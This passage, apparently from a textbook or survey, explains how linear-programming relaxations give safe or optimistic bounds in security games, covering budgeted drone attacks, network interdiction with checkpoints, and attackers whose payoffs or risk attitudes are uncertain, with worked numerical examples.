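A budget can also limit movement. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) represents a city as a graph whose nodes are small areas. Each attacking drone can make a limited number of strikes and travel a limited distance before its battery runs out. The defender also has drones, which destroy any attacking drone they meet. After an attacking drone's first strike, she learns where it is and can redirect her drones, but the attacker does not see where hers are.

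The number of possible flight plans is enormous, and some of the cities in the study have more than 200,000 nodes. The algorithm, called S2D2, therefore groups nodes into neighbourhoods and solves a game with one attacking and one defending drone in each. It then distributes the defending drones over the neighbourhoods with an extension of Korzhyk and colleagues' equilibrium method. Mutzari and colleagues tested S2D2 on data from 80 cities, and the defender did better with it than with greedy methods based on earlier work. Experts supplied the target values for six of the cities. Small changes in the values led to proportionate changes in the results.

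Unlike a relaxation, treating each drone as if it stayed in one neighbourhood takes options away from the attacker, so the calculated loss is not automatically an upper limit. Mutzari and colleagues recognise that real drones are not restricted this way. They give conditions on the city's layout under which S2D2 comes within a known distance of the best commitment, but not every real city meets them.

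A relaxation would ignore the batteries, so four drones with three strikes each become an attacker who can hit any 12 nodes. The LP for attacks of equal cost then gives a defence with fixed positions and a certified loss. The result would probably be very cautious, since the relaxation also ignores that a destroyed drone cannot carry out its remaining strikes and that the defender can move. But it holds for any street plan, and the LP is still small enough to solve for a large city.

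### An unknown number of attacks

The defender often does not know how many attacks to expect. Planning for the largest plausible number is another relaxation, because an attacker who can strike twice can also choose to strike once. In the example with values 10, 6 and 1, the plan for two attacks guarantees a loss of at most 6.4 whether one or two come. If only one comes, the loss is 5.4, compared with 3.75 under the plan for one attack. If the defender plans for one attack and suffers two, the loss is 7.5 instead of 6.4. Overestimating the number of attacks therefore adds more to the loss in this example (1.65) than underestimating it (1.1).

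If the defender can put probabilities on the number of attacks, she can minimise the average loss instead. In a zero-sum game this is still an LP, with a separate set of dual variables for each possible number of attacks and the resulting losses weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the plan for a single attack is best if the probability of two attacks is below 60 per cent, and the plan for two is best above that.

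*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves the general-sum version, in which attackers have their own payoffs. Its examples include a hacker who takes over more machines over time and poachers who set more snares in some seasons than in others. Because of the separate payoffs, the programme needs yes-or-no variables to record which targets each type of attacker hits at each intensity, so it is no longer an LP. The problem is simplified by the fact that attacks are nested, meaning that for a given defence, an attacker who gains an extra strike keeps his previous targets and adds the next best one.

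The defender may have no reliable probabilities. Chen and colleagues let the number of attackers, their types and their intensities change arbitrarily from round to round, and measure the defender's regret, which is how much worse she does in total than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, their algorithms keep the expected regret within a constant multiple of √T, even when she sees only the combined outcome of each round and not who attacked or how strongly. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

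This guarantee applies to averages over a long series of attacks. It suits a park ranger who faces poachers every week better than an airport that might face one serious attack in twenty years. The airport has almost no attacks to learn from, so a limit on the loss from a single attack is more useful to it, even if the plan that provides this limit is overcautious.

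## An intruder who must cross a network

Many attackers have to travel before they can do damage. A car bomber drives in from the edge of a city, a smuggler crosses a border region, and a hacker moves from one machine to the next. A planner can model the terrain as a network of junctions and roads. The intruder picks a route from an entry point to a target, and the defender puts checkpoints on some of the roads. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied the basic game as a simplified model of drug interdiction, with one evader and one inspector who picks a road at random. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) draws on games of this kind to protect company networks, where the roads are steps from one compromised account or machine to another.

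The intruder usually has limited time, because he must arrive before an event ends or someone raises the alarm. This time limit is the constraint to relax here.

### The route as a linear programme

Let x_e be the probability that the defender's single checkpoint is on road e, τ_e the number of minutes it takes to travel that road, and T the intruder's time limit in minutes. The checkpoint can be on only one road at a time, so the probability that it stops the intruder is the sum of x_e along his route. If the defender loses 1 when he crosses successfully, her expected loss is 1 minus that sum. The intruder therefore wants the route with the smallest sum among those that take at most T minutes.

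Finding the intruder's best route within a time limit is a constrained shortest-path problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose the network is a chain of junctions with two roads between each pair of neighbours, a fast one that the defender watches and a slow one that she does not. The intruder has to choose where to take the slow road without exceeding his time limit, which is a knapsack problem with minutes as the weights. Without the time limit, he faces an ordinary shortest-path problem with x_e as the length of each road, which a computer solves almost instantly.

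To write the unlimited version as an LP, let y_e be the amount of "intruder" that flows along road e:

minimise Σ x_e y_e subject to: one unit leaves the entry s, one unit arrives at the target t, inflow equals outflow at every other junction, and y_e ≥ 0.

These constraints allow the intruder to be split, with half of him on each of two routes. Such a split is an average of whole routes and cannot do better for him than the best of them, so the LP always has a single whole route among its optimal solutions. *Bi-Parameterized Two-Stage Stochastic Min-Max and Min-Min Mixed Integer Programs* (2025) describes this property as well known and notes that adding a limit on a resource such as time removes it.

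The dual has one variable for each flow constraint, which means one for each junction. Call it the potential d_v. The dual is

maximise d_t subject to d_s = 0 and d_v ≤ d_u + x_e for every road e from u to v.

Adding up these inequalities along any route from s to t shows that d_t is at most the total coverage of that route. At the optimum, d_t equals the coverage of the least protected route. Merging this with the defender's choice of x, and allowing several targets with values c_i, gives

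minimise L
subject to L ≥ c_i(1 − d_i) for every target i,
d_v ≤ d_u + x_e for every road e from u to v,
d_s = 0 at every entry point, Σ x_e ≤ 1 and x_e ≥ 0.

*Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, by Tsai, Yin and colleagues, proposes essentially this programme for the Seoul subway, which has more than 250 stations, with police on trains as the checkpoints. The programme stays small even when there are too many routes to list. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, by Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), models southern Mumbai with about 250 junctions and 600 streets. On that network, the programme would have roughly 850 variables, while the number of possible routes is at least a trillion. If a checkpoint on road e catches a passing intruder only with probability p_e, then p_e x_e replaces x_e.

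With a single target, the defender should spread her checkpoints evenly at random over a minimum cut, the smallest set of roads that every route must cross. If the cut has k roads and she has r checkpoints, with r at most k, every route meets a checkpoint with probability at least r/k. She cannot do better, because a network whose minimum cut has k roads also contains k routes that share no road. An intruder who picks one of these routes at random meets a checkpoint with probability at most r/k, since each checkpoint lies on at most one of them. Tsai and colleagues give this proof and credit the technique to Washburn and Wood.

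### Three routes and a deadline

Suppose three separate routes lead to one target and take 30, 40 and 90 minutes. The intruder has 50 minutes and the defender has one checkpoint.

If the defender drops the time limit, the minimum cut has three roads, so she covers each route with probability 1/3 and guarantees a loss of at most 2/3. The real intruder takes one of the first two routes and causes that loss. Her best policy is to leave the third route uncovered and cover each of the others with probability 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/2. Accounting for the time limit therefore reduces her loss by 1/6, a quarter of the original 2/3.

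Acting on that knowledge increases the loss if the knowledge is wrong. If the intruder knows a short cut that lets him use the third route, the policy that guards only the other two never stops him, and the loss is 1 instead of the 2/3 under the cautious policy. Let q be the probability that he can use the third route. The average loss from guarding only two routes is then (1 + q)/2, which is lower than the cautious policy's loss only when q is below 1/3. Shifting part of the coverage to the third route never beats both policies, because the average loss changes linearly between them.

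The excess loss can be far larger than in this example. If only one of ten separate routes is fast enough, the best policy stops every intruder and the cautious policy stops a tenth. Fractions could at most double the defender's loss against the budgeted attacker of the previous section, but no such factor limits the loss here, because the best loss can be zero.

A planner can keep part of the limit. Leaving Σ τ_e y_e ≤ T in the intruder's LP adds one price λ per minute to the merged programme, whose potentials now satisfy

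d_v ≤ d_u + x_e + λτ_e,

with d_t − λT in place of d_t as the certified chance of stopping him. The imagined intruder may split himself over several routes as long as their average time is within the limit. In the example he puts 4/11 on each of the short routes and 3/11 on the long one, which averages exactly 50 minutes.

| How the planner treats the limit | Coverage of the three routes | Certified loss | Loss if the limit is real | Loss if route 3 is usable |
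|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Applies it to the average time | 6/11, 5/11, 0 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Applies it exactly | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The certificate in the second row hardly improves, but the policy recovers most of what the defender lost by dropping the limit. This result depends on the numbers used. With a limit of 54 minutes, an equal split over the three routes is allowed because it averages 53⅓ minutes, so the constraint has no effect and the results are the same as in the first row.

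When travel times are small whole numbers of minutes, the defender can enforce the deadline T exactly. She makes a copy of each junction for each minute up to T, so that a road of τ minutes leads from the copy of u at minute k to the copy of v at minute k + τ. The routes in this larger network are exactly those that meet the deadline. All copies of a road share the same x_e, so the merged programme is still an LP. For the Mumbai network with a one-hour deadline, it needs about 15,000 potentials, which is manageable. If the times are not whole minutes, rounding them down keeps the guarantee, because it makes the imagined intruder slightly faster than the real one.

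The problem is therefore hard in practice only when times need fine resolution or when several limits, such as time, fuel and money, apply together. Each added limit multiplies the number of copies. *Rapport de recherche sur le problème du plus court chemin contraint* (2008) recommends searching a similar grid of possible values by dynamic programming, and warns that with two or more resources a method may fail to find even one feasible route.

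### When coverages stop adding up

The sum of coverages is the exact chance of detection because a single checkpoint cannot be in two places. With two or more, a route may meet several checkpoints on the same day, and the second adds nothing once the first has stopped the intruder. If the defender places checkpoints independently, he gets through with probability

Π(1 − x_e), the product over the roads on his route.

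Two checkpoints that are each independently present half the time stop the intruder with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent. Adding their individual probabilities gives 100 per cent.

An LP that keeps the sum therefore overstates detection and understates the loss. Unlike in a safe relaxation, the imagined intruder is weaker than the real one, because the sum counts a second checkpoint as stopping him even on days when the first already has. The LP's optimal value is then a lower bound on the loss instead of a certificate. The programme differs from the safe one only in having Σ x_e ≤ r in place of Σ x_e ≤ 1, so a planner can easily miss the change.

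Jain and colleagues built a small network that shows how the LP can understate the defender's loss. Three parallel roads lead from the entry to target 1, which is worth 1, and a single road leads on from there to target 2, which is worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. The LP covers each of the three roads with probability 0.6 and the onward road with probability 0.2. By the LP's calculation, an intruder bound for target 2 gets through with probability 0.2, and the loss is 0.4 at either target. But whenever one checkpoint is on the onward road, the other is on one of the three earlier roads, and an intruder who takes that road meets both. Even the best daily schedule with these coverages therefore stops him with probability 11/15, so the loss at target 2 is 8/15, or 0.53. (Jain and colleagues put the highest possible detection probability at 3/5, but their general formula gives 11/15.)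 If the checkpoints are placed independently with the same coverages, the loss is 0.64. If the coverages can change, the best schedule has a loss of 4/9, or 0.44.

The error grows with the value of target 2. If target 2 is worth 60, the LP gives a loss of 0.50, but the best schedule with the LP's coverages loses 10.2. A defender who always blocks the onward road and places her second checkpoint at random on one of the other three loses 0.67.

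Jain and colleagues tested RANGER, a method for city road networks that Tsai, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Urban Security*. It solves the LP with sums and then samples daily postings. On Mumbai street networks with 45 junctions, two checkpoints and target values up to 1,000, its policy was suboptimal in 90 per cent of trials, with an average error of 215 and a largest error of 721. On networks with 129 junctions, it was suboptimal in every trial.

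Tsai and colleagues prove a guarantee for several checkpoints: with r of them, sampling achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/r)^r of the optimum, which is 75 per cent for two checkpoints and falls towards 63 per cent as r grows. This is consistent with the unbounded error because their objective is the value that survives, meaning the total value of the targets minus the expected damage. A policy can preserve most of that value and still lose many times more than a better policy would. In the network with a target worth 60, the total is 61. A loss of 10.2 leaves 50.8, which is 84 per cent of the 60.3 that the better policy leaves, although the loss is 15 times as large.

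### Which way Wang's bound goes

Wang (2020) compares the two formulations in *Balance Between Scalability and Optimality in Network Security Games*. In the first, the checkpoints work independently and the attacker's payoff contains the product. In the second, Wang replaces the probability of detection with the sum of coverages, capped at 1. He calls this a "lower bound formulation" and writes that it will "underestimate the defender payoff".

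The formulas give the opposite result for the defender. The capped sum is never below the true chance of detection, and the attacker prefers to escape detection, so the linear version understates his payoff for every defence. In a zero-sum game, it therefore overstates hers. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the attacker's payoff, which equals the defender's loss. A planner who takes "underestimate the defender payoff" to mean that the estimate is cautious will report a loss that the real attacker can exceed.

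Wang also states, without a proof, that the optimum of the linear problem approximates the true optimum within a factor of (1 − 1/e)², or about 0.40. If this factor means the ratio of the two optimal payoffs, the claim fails in a variant of Jain and colleagues' network. In this variant, ten parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, and five parallel roads lead on from there to a target worth 1,000. The defender has nine checkpoints on average, and a captured attacker gets a payoff of zero. In the linear problem, she can cover each of the first ten roads with probability 0.8 and each of the five onward roads with probability 0.2. These coverages add up to 1 on any route to the second target, so the optimal loss is about 0.2. With independent checkpoints, she has to close the five onward roads almost completely, and her smallest possible loss is about 0.6, which makes the ratio about a third.

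For any fixed defence with independent checkpoints, the true chance of detection is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the capped sum. If the LP gives a detection rate of 90 per cent, the defender can count on about 57 per cent.

### Bounds on the safe side

A safe replacement has to understate detection. The simplest is the highest checkpoint probability of any road on the route. If one road has a checkpoint with probability 0.6, the defender stops the intruder at least 60 per cent of the time, whether she places the other checkpoints independently or coordinates them through any daily schedule.

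It does not fit directly into an LP, because the defender would be maximising a maximum. She can avoid this by choosing a cut for each target in advance, such as the bridges into a district, and requiring

L ≥ c_i(1 − x_e) for every road e in the cut around target i.

Every route to a target crosses that target's cut, so the certificate is valid for any choice of cuts, though a poor choice makes it looser. With one target and a minimum cut, the bound gives the optimal r/k, so assuming a stronger attacker does not loosen it.

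If the checkpoints are independent, another bound gives credit for meeting several of them. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the intruder gets through with probability at most e^(−d), where d is the sum of coverages on his route. The defender can keep the potentials of the original LP, let them exceed 1, and

minimise ℓ subject to ℓ ≥ ln c_i − d_i for every target i,

with the same constraints on d and x. The certified loss is e^ℓ. On a route with ten checkpoints that are each present a fifth of the time, the largest single coverage certifies detection of only 20 per cent. The exponential bound certifies 86 per cent, and the true figure is 89.

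The table applies the different methods to Jain and colleagues' first example, with independent checkpoints and two of them in place on average.

| Method | Each of the three roads | Onward road | Loss the method reports | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coverages | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Largest single coverage | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Exponential bound | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
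| Best independent policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The calculated loss is higher under both safe methods than under the sum, but the actual loss is lower. Using the sum leaves too little coverage on the onward road because it counts coverage there as additional to all the coverage the intruder has already passed.

### Inspecting packets

In a computer network, it can be accurate to model checks as independent. In *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012) consider an attacker who controls several machines and sends malicious packets from them to valuable targets. Firewalls and proxy servers along the way each inspect a random fraction of the traffic. Inspection slows the network, so the total amount of inspected traffic is limited. Routing rules determine each packet's path, and the attacker chooses only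 which target to attack from each source.

Vaněk and colleagues keep the product. Their algorithm, Grande, raises inspection rates in small steps, such as 1 per cent. At each step it computes the attacker's best reply to the current rates, finds the node where one more step would reduce the damage most per unit of inspected traffic, and raises the rate there. It stops when the inspection budget runs out.

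They claim that Grande achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the optimum in the zero-sum version of the game, where the attacker incurs no penalty for a detected packet. The claim relies on a known result that greedy selection does well when returns diminish. Each extra inspection does help less than the one before against a fixed attack, but here the attacker can respond to the defence. If he can choose between two entry points, guarding only one has no benefit because he uses the other, so the whole benefit comes from adding the second guard. Returns against the worst attack can therefore increase, and the standard greedy guarantee does not carry over automatically.

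The calculation of the attacker's best reply has a flaw that matters more for a certificate. It assigns targets to sources one at a time, always taking the pair that adds the most damage. Vaněk and colleagues offer a proof that this is optimal, but the proof swaps a pair into a rival plan without checking that the pair's source is still free. Suppose that two targets are worth 1 each. Packets from source 1 always reach target 1 and reach target 2 with probability 0.9, while packets from source 2 reach target 1 with probability 0.9 and never reach target 2. The greedy method sends source 1 to target 1, which leaves source 2 with nothing to add, so the total damage is 1. Sending source 1 to target 2 and source 2 to target 1 does damage of 1.8. The greedy attacker can therefore do less damage than the real one, so his damage is not a safe bound. Twice his damage is a safe bound, because greedy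 assignment always finds at least half of the best damage in problems of this type.

In experiments, Grande scaled far better than the alternatives. In the version with penalties, a general nonlinear solver took more than three minutes on average for three sources and three targets. Grande handled 20 sources and four targets in seconds, and a network with 2,000 nodes, 200 sources and 20 targets in about 50 hours. Vaněk and colleagues measured Grande's error, as a share of the targets' total value, on 50 small networks with two sources and two targets. The error averaged below 10 per cent with steps of 1 per cent, and below 5 per cent with steps of 0.1 per cent. With steps of 10 per cent, results ranged from nearly optimal to completely ineffective.

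### Generating routes as needed

With several checkpoints, coverage probabilities no longer determine the defender's loss, so she has to work with whole daily postings to find the true optimum. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) studies a related game, in which the opponent sends as much flow as possible through a network and the defender removes links at random. If she can remove one link, she can compute the optimal mixed strategy in polynomial time. In the version that assigns flow to whole paths, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of links from two up.

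Jain and colleagues' algorithm, RUGGED, extends the constraint generation described earlier to both players. It starts with a few postings and a few routes, and uses an LP to solve the zero-sum game limited to those choices. It then searches all postings for the best reply to the current mixture of routes, and all routes for the best reply to the current mixture of postings. It adds both replies to the game and repeats the process until neither search finds an improvement. This scheme is called double oracle, after the two searches.

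Both searches are NP-hard, even with one entry and one target. The intruder's search is harder than the easy shortest-path problem he faced with one checkpoint, because the danger a road adds now depends on which other roads on his route have checkpoints on the same days. RUGGED solves each search as a mixed-integer programme, an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers handle these by systematic trial and elimination, without a guarantee of finishing quickly.

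For the Mumbai network with 252 junctions, RUGGED took 17 seconds with one checkpoint and about nine and a half hours with four, on a desktop computer of the time. With 45 junctions and four checkpoints it took 33 seconds. A planner can stop before reaching the exact solution, because each round gives bounds on the damage. The intruder's best reply to the current defence does the most damage possible against it, which gives an upper bound for that defence. The search for the defender's best reply gives a lower bound on the damage that any defence must allow. In one test the gap between the two bounds fell to within 1 per cent of the largest possible target value after about 210 rounds, compared with 310 for the exact solution.

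RUGGED does not limit the intruder's time, but adding a limit would take only one extra constraint in the search for routes. The relaxation matters less when the planner already has to solve hard problems.

### Stealthy intruders in 2026

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), the intruder is already somewhere inside a computer network and moves towards a critical machine while the defender is away. She returns at random moments. In the experiments, he makes two moves per unit of time on average and she returns once, so he completes n steps before her return with probability (2/3)^n. He completes a two-step route in time 44 per cent of the time and a five-step route 13 per cent.

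A random deadline of this kind is easier to handle than a fixed one. Kouam and Rass record both the intruder's position and the number of steps he has taken, but with this timing his chance of completing one more step is 2/3 whatever he has done before, so recording his position is enough. The time limit then becomes a discount of one third per step. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) uses the same method in continuous time, weighting an attack that takes time T by e^(−λT), the probability that a random deadline has not yet passed.

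The defender in Kouam and Rass's model chooses a fixed set of nodes for detectors that never fail. Let x_u be 1 if node u has a detector, and let v_u be the intruder's best chance of reaching the target from u. For every step from u to w,

v_u ≥ (2/3)(1 − x_u)v_w.

The v's play the part of the potentials in the route LP, but the defence now multiplies them. Kouam and Rass remove the product with auxiliary variables, and the result amounts to

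v_u ≥ (2/3)(v_w − x_u) and v_u ≥ 0,

which is exact as long as every x_u is 0 or 1. The defender therefore has to solve a mixed-integer programme. If she let x_u take fractions to get an LP and read them as coverage probabilities, she would be subtracting coverages where she should multiply, and the LP would again be optimistic.

Kouam and Rass tested the method on three attack graphs, two for industrial robots and one for a deliberately vulnerable cloud application called Unguard. The largest has 33 nodes and 57 links. With five detectors on Unguard, the intruder succeeded 9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent when the defender assumed the intruder would take a shortest path. On one of the robots, a mobile transporter with few alternative routes, the figures were 2.5 and 16.7 per cent. An intruder who sticks to the shortest path is weaker than the real one, who switches to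 a parallel route once the defender blocks that path. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* also warns that assuming a heuristic attacker can be very harmful.

The reported success rates are averages over the intruder's possible starting points, which the defender considers equally likely. An intruder who starts next to the target succeeds more often than this average, so the figures are not worst-case guarantees. A cautious planner could assume that the intruder chooses his starting point, and minimise the largest v_u instead of the mean. The resulting programme would be no harder to write down.

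The fixed placement also protects the network less well than a randomised one would. Kouam and Rass chose it because companies find randomised responses hard to carry out. In their small example, two short routes each succeed with probability 0.80, a long one succeeds with probability 0.35, and the defender has one detector. Wherever she puts it, an intruder who knows its position takes an unprotected short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. If she tossed a coin each time to decide which short route to protect, and he knew only the odds, his best chance would be 0.40.

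## An attacker whose aims and knowledge are uncertain

The budgeted attacker and the intruder both wanted to hurt the defender as much as possible, but many real attackers have other aims. A thief prefers what he can resell, and a group seeking publicity prefers targets that will draw news coverage. A defender who knows these preferences can move guards away from targets the attacker does not want. If she is wrong about them, she may leave her most valuable target exposed.

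Suppose there are two targets, A and B, and one guard. If an attack on A succeeds, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 2. If an attack on B succeeds, she loses 4 and he gains 8. If the guard is at the target he attacks, neither side gains or loses anything. Let x be the probability that the guard is at A, and 1 − x the probability that the guard is at B. The attacker expects 2(1 − x) from A and 8x from B, so he prefers B whenever x is above 0.2. The defender then loses 4x on average, so she wants x to be as low as possible without driving him to A. Her Stackelberg policy is x = 0.2. The attacker is indifferent there, and if he breaks the tie in her favour, she loses 0.8 on average.

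The worst-case policy does not depend on the attacker's gains. It equalises the losses 10(1 − x) and 4x, which gives x = 5/7 and a loss of 2.86 at either target. The attacker in the example would hit B and cause that loss, so under this policy the defender loses more than three times as much as she has to.

Suppose the attacker's gain at A is really 2.1. Under the Stackelberg policy he expects 1.68 from A and 1.6 from B, so he attacks A and the defender loses 8. An error of 5 per cent in one estimate has multiplied her loss by ten. Under the worst-case policy she still loses 2.86.

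### Why best responses need more than one linear programme

Let v_i be the defender's loss and u_i the attacker's gain if he hits target i while it is unguarded. He chooses target i only if u_i(1 − x_i) is at least as large as u_j(1 − x_j) for every other target j. For a given i, these conditions are linear in the coverage probabilities, so the standard method can solve one LP for each target he might attack and keep the best result. In the example, the LP for B gives a loss of 0.8. The LP for A requires x to be at most 0.2, which makes the loss at least 8, so the defender keeps the solution for B.

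Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge these LPs into one LP with a separate block of variables for each possible response. They prove that it always has an optimal solution that uses only one block. On most types of random game with 50 strategies per player, solving the merged programme was much faster than solving the separate ones, although preliminary tests suggested that it scales less well to larger games.

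Planning a defence is not hard against a single attacker who strikes once and whose gains are known. It is harder when the attacker could be any of several types, each with his own gains, because the defender then has to consider every combination of the types' responses. Ten targets and five types give 100,000 combinations, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

The usual approach is a mixed-integer programme. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, give the standard version for one attacker type. Written with losses instead of payoffs, it is

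minimise t
subject to t ≥ v_i(1 − x_i) − M(1 − q_i) for every i,
0 ≤ d − u_i(1 − x_i) ≤ M(1 − q_i) for every i,
Σ q_i = 1 and q_i = 0 or 1 for every i,

together with the usual limits on x. The variable q_i is 1 for the target that the attacker hits, d is his highest expected gain, and M is a number so large that it switches off a constraint wherever q_i is 0. The second line makes sure that the chosen target is a best response, and the first counts the defender's loss only at that target.

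To get the worst-case LP, the planner sets every q_i to 1 in the first line and deletes the other two, leaving t ≥ v_i(1 − x_i) for every i. This relaxes the requirement that the attacker serve his own interests, so the certified loss holds whatever he wants.

Letting the q_i take fractional values also produces an LP, but it overestimates the defender's gain. If every q_i equals 1/n, the large M stops the first line from binding for any of the n targets, and the LP gives the defender an enormous gain.

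### Policies that depend on a tie

A jump like the one from 0.8 to 8 can occur with other numbers too. As long as the attacker prefers B, the defender gains by moving the guard away from A, so her best policy is at the point where he is about to switch to A.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. They prove that for almost every choice of the leader's payoffs, the optimal commitment is unique, and that it is unstable if it is randomised. Because the result covers almost all games rather than all of them, it does not automatically apply to every security game, a special class in which payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has a guard. In zero-sum games every optimal commitment is stable, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally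 bad for the defender.

The defender can break the tie by accepting a slightly larger loss. With x = 0.21 the attacker expects 1.68 from B and 1.58 from A, so he strictly prefers B, and she loses 0.84. The usual justification for assuming that he breaks ties in her favour is that she can bring her loss as close to 0.8 as she likes without depending on how he breaks them. But if his gain at A is above 2.13 instead of the assumed 2, he attacks A and she loses 7.9.

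Bulinski and colleagues also show that the drop at the edge is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly random between −W and W, the probability that the optimal commitment is randomised and has a drop of at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W. How far the defender should stay from the edge depends on how wrong her estimates might be.

### Adding attacks that cannot happen

A planner can safely assume that an attacker has options he lacks if the attacker wants to cause the greatest loss, but the same assumption can be disastrous if the attacker pursues his own gains.

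Suppose the example also has a decoy, a third target worth 9 to the attacker and nothing to the defender. The real attacker cannot reach it, but the planner has left out this restriction to simplify the model. The attacker can expect at most 8 from B and 2 from A, so in the model he goes for the decoy whatever the defender does, and the defender loses nothing. Every policy is therefore optimal in the model, and the solver may return any of them. If the returned policy keeps the guard at B permanently, the real attacker hits A and the defender loses 10.

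In the worst-case LP, the decoy only adds the constraint t ≥ 0, which changes nothing. So it is safe to enlarge the attack set only if the planner judges each attack by the defender's loss.

A planner who wants to use the attacker's gains can still allow for doubtful options by keeping two lists. The first contains the attacks she is sure he can carry out, and these determine the minimum he can expect to gain. The second contains every attack he might be able to carry out. All of these are candidates, and she rules one out only if it gives him less than that minimum. The decoy is only on the second list, so A and B remain candidates.

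### Gains known within a range

The two lists are close to the method in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013), where the defender knows only the lowest and highest possible values of each of the attacker's payoffs. For a given policy, let R be the largest, across targets, of the attacker's lowest possible expected gains. He can always get at least R, so he never attacks a target whose highest possible expected gain is below R. The remaining targets form the potential attack set, and the defender chooses the policy that minimises the largest loss in that set.

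Suppose that the attacker's gain is between 1 and 3 at A and between 6 and 10 at B. He expects at most 3(1 − x) from A and at least 6x from B, so A is no longer in the potential attack set when x exceeds 1/3. The defender guards A with a probability just above 1/3 and loses 1.33, whatever the attacker's gains are within these ranges. That is more than the 0.8 she would lose if her best estimates were exactly right, but less than half the 2.86 she would lose under the worst-case policy.

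A single LP cannot solve this problem, because the potential attack set depends on the policy. Kiekintveld and colleagues instead ask whether the defender can limit her loss to a given level D, and narrow down D by binary search. For each D, they guess which target determines R. Every other target then needs enough coverage either to reduce the loss there to D or to drop out of the potential attack set, whichever takes less. If B determines R in the example, the defender must guard B with probability 1 − D/4 to limit the loss there to D. The attacker can then expect at least R = 6D/4 from B, and A drops out if its coverage is 1 − R/3, or 1 − D/2. The two coverages add up to 2 − 3D/4, which one guard can provide if D is at least 4/3. Guessing A instead leads to a larger loss.

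With n targets and a tolerance of ε, the method takes time proportional to n² log(1/ε). It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a mixed-integer programme took for 300. The paper's formulas for the required coverage have covered and uncovered the wrong way round, so an implementation that followed them would treat a target needing no guard as needing one permanently. In 200 random games, the interval policy did only slightly worse against an attacker with the expected payoffs than a policy computed without uncertainty. As the ranges grew, it also did better against an attacker who always picked the target worst for the defender.

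Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested the method on problems where the defender has a full probability distribution for each gain. They centred each range on the mean and tuned its width by experiment. The resulting policies did better than the best earlier methods when the distributions were uniform and slightly worse when they were bell-shaped. Treating the mean gains as exact did poorly in every test.

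Ranges for the attacker's gains don't help the defender if they are too wide. In the example, only the ratio of the gain at A to the gain at B affects the attacker's choice. For a zero-sum attacker, whose gains equal the defender's losses, this ratio is 10/4, or 2.5. If the ranges allow it, the defender cannot do better than the worst-case policy, because a zero-sum attacker causes the greatest possible loss under any policy she chooses. With any number of targets, information about the attacker's aims improves her guarantee only if it rules out an attacker whose aims are exactly opposed to hers.

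### Attitudes to risk

The defender may know an attacker's gains but not his attitude to risk. Qian and colleagues cite research concluding that planners in terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, are risk-averse because their resources are limited. A risk-averse attacker prefers a likely small gain to an unlikely large one with the same average. At x = 0.2, the attacker in the example chooses between a gain of 2 with probability 0.8 and a gain of 8 with probability 0.2. Both average 1.6, so a risk-averse attacker takes the first and attacks A. Qian and colleagues give a similar two-target example in which the defender's loss from misjudging the attacker's attitude to risk can be arbitrarily large.

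Qian and colleagues plan for every degree of risk aversion at once. However risk-averse the attacker is, he prefers a gain of 8 to a gain of 2 at equal odds. With x = 1/2 he therefore always hits B, and the defender loses 2. At any lower x, a sufficiently risk-averse attacker would prefer A. For larger games, they compute such policies with an algorithm called BeRRA, which also searches over the achievable loss and solves a series of LPs. Giving each payoff its own range would be too cautious here, because one attitude to risk applies to all the payoffs. In zero-sum games the defender does not need to model the attacker's attitude to risk, which fits the argument about ranges, since a risk-neutral attacker is one of the possibilities.

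The table shows what the defender loses under each policy for four attackers, all of them risk-neutral.

| Policy | Probability of guarding A | Gains 2 and 8 | Gains 2.1 and 8 | Gains 6 and 8 | Gains 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Ranges of 1–3 and 6–10 | just above 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Any risk-averse attacker | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
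| Worst case | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The attacker may also make mistakes. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, have the leader plan for any response that gives the follower a payoff within δ of his best. In the example, she raises x to just above 0.2 + δ/10 and loses 0.8 + 0.4δ, or 1.2 if δ is 1. This approach treats all mistakes within δ alike, whereas behavioural models and the method MATCH are meant to reflect how people actually deviate.

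### An attacker who hides his aims

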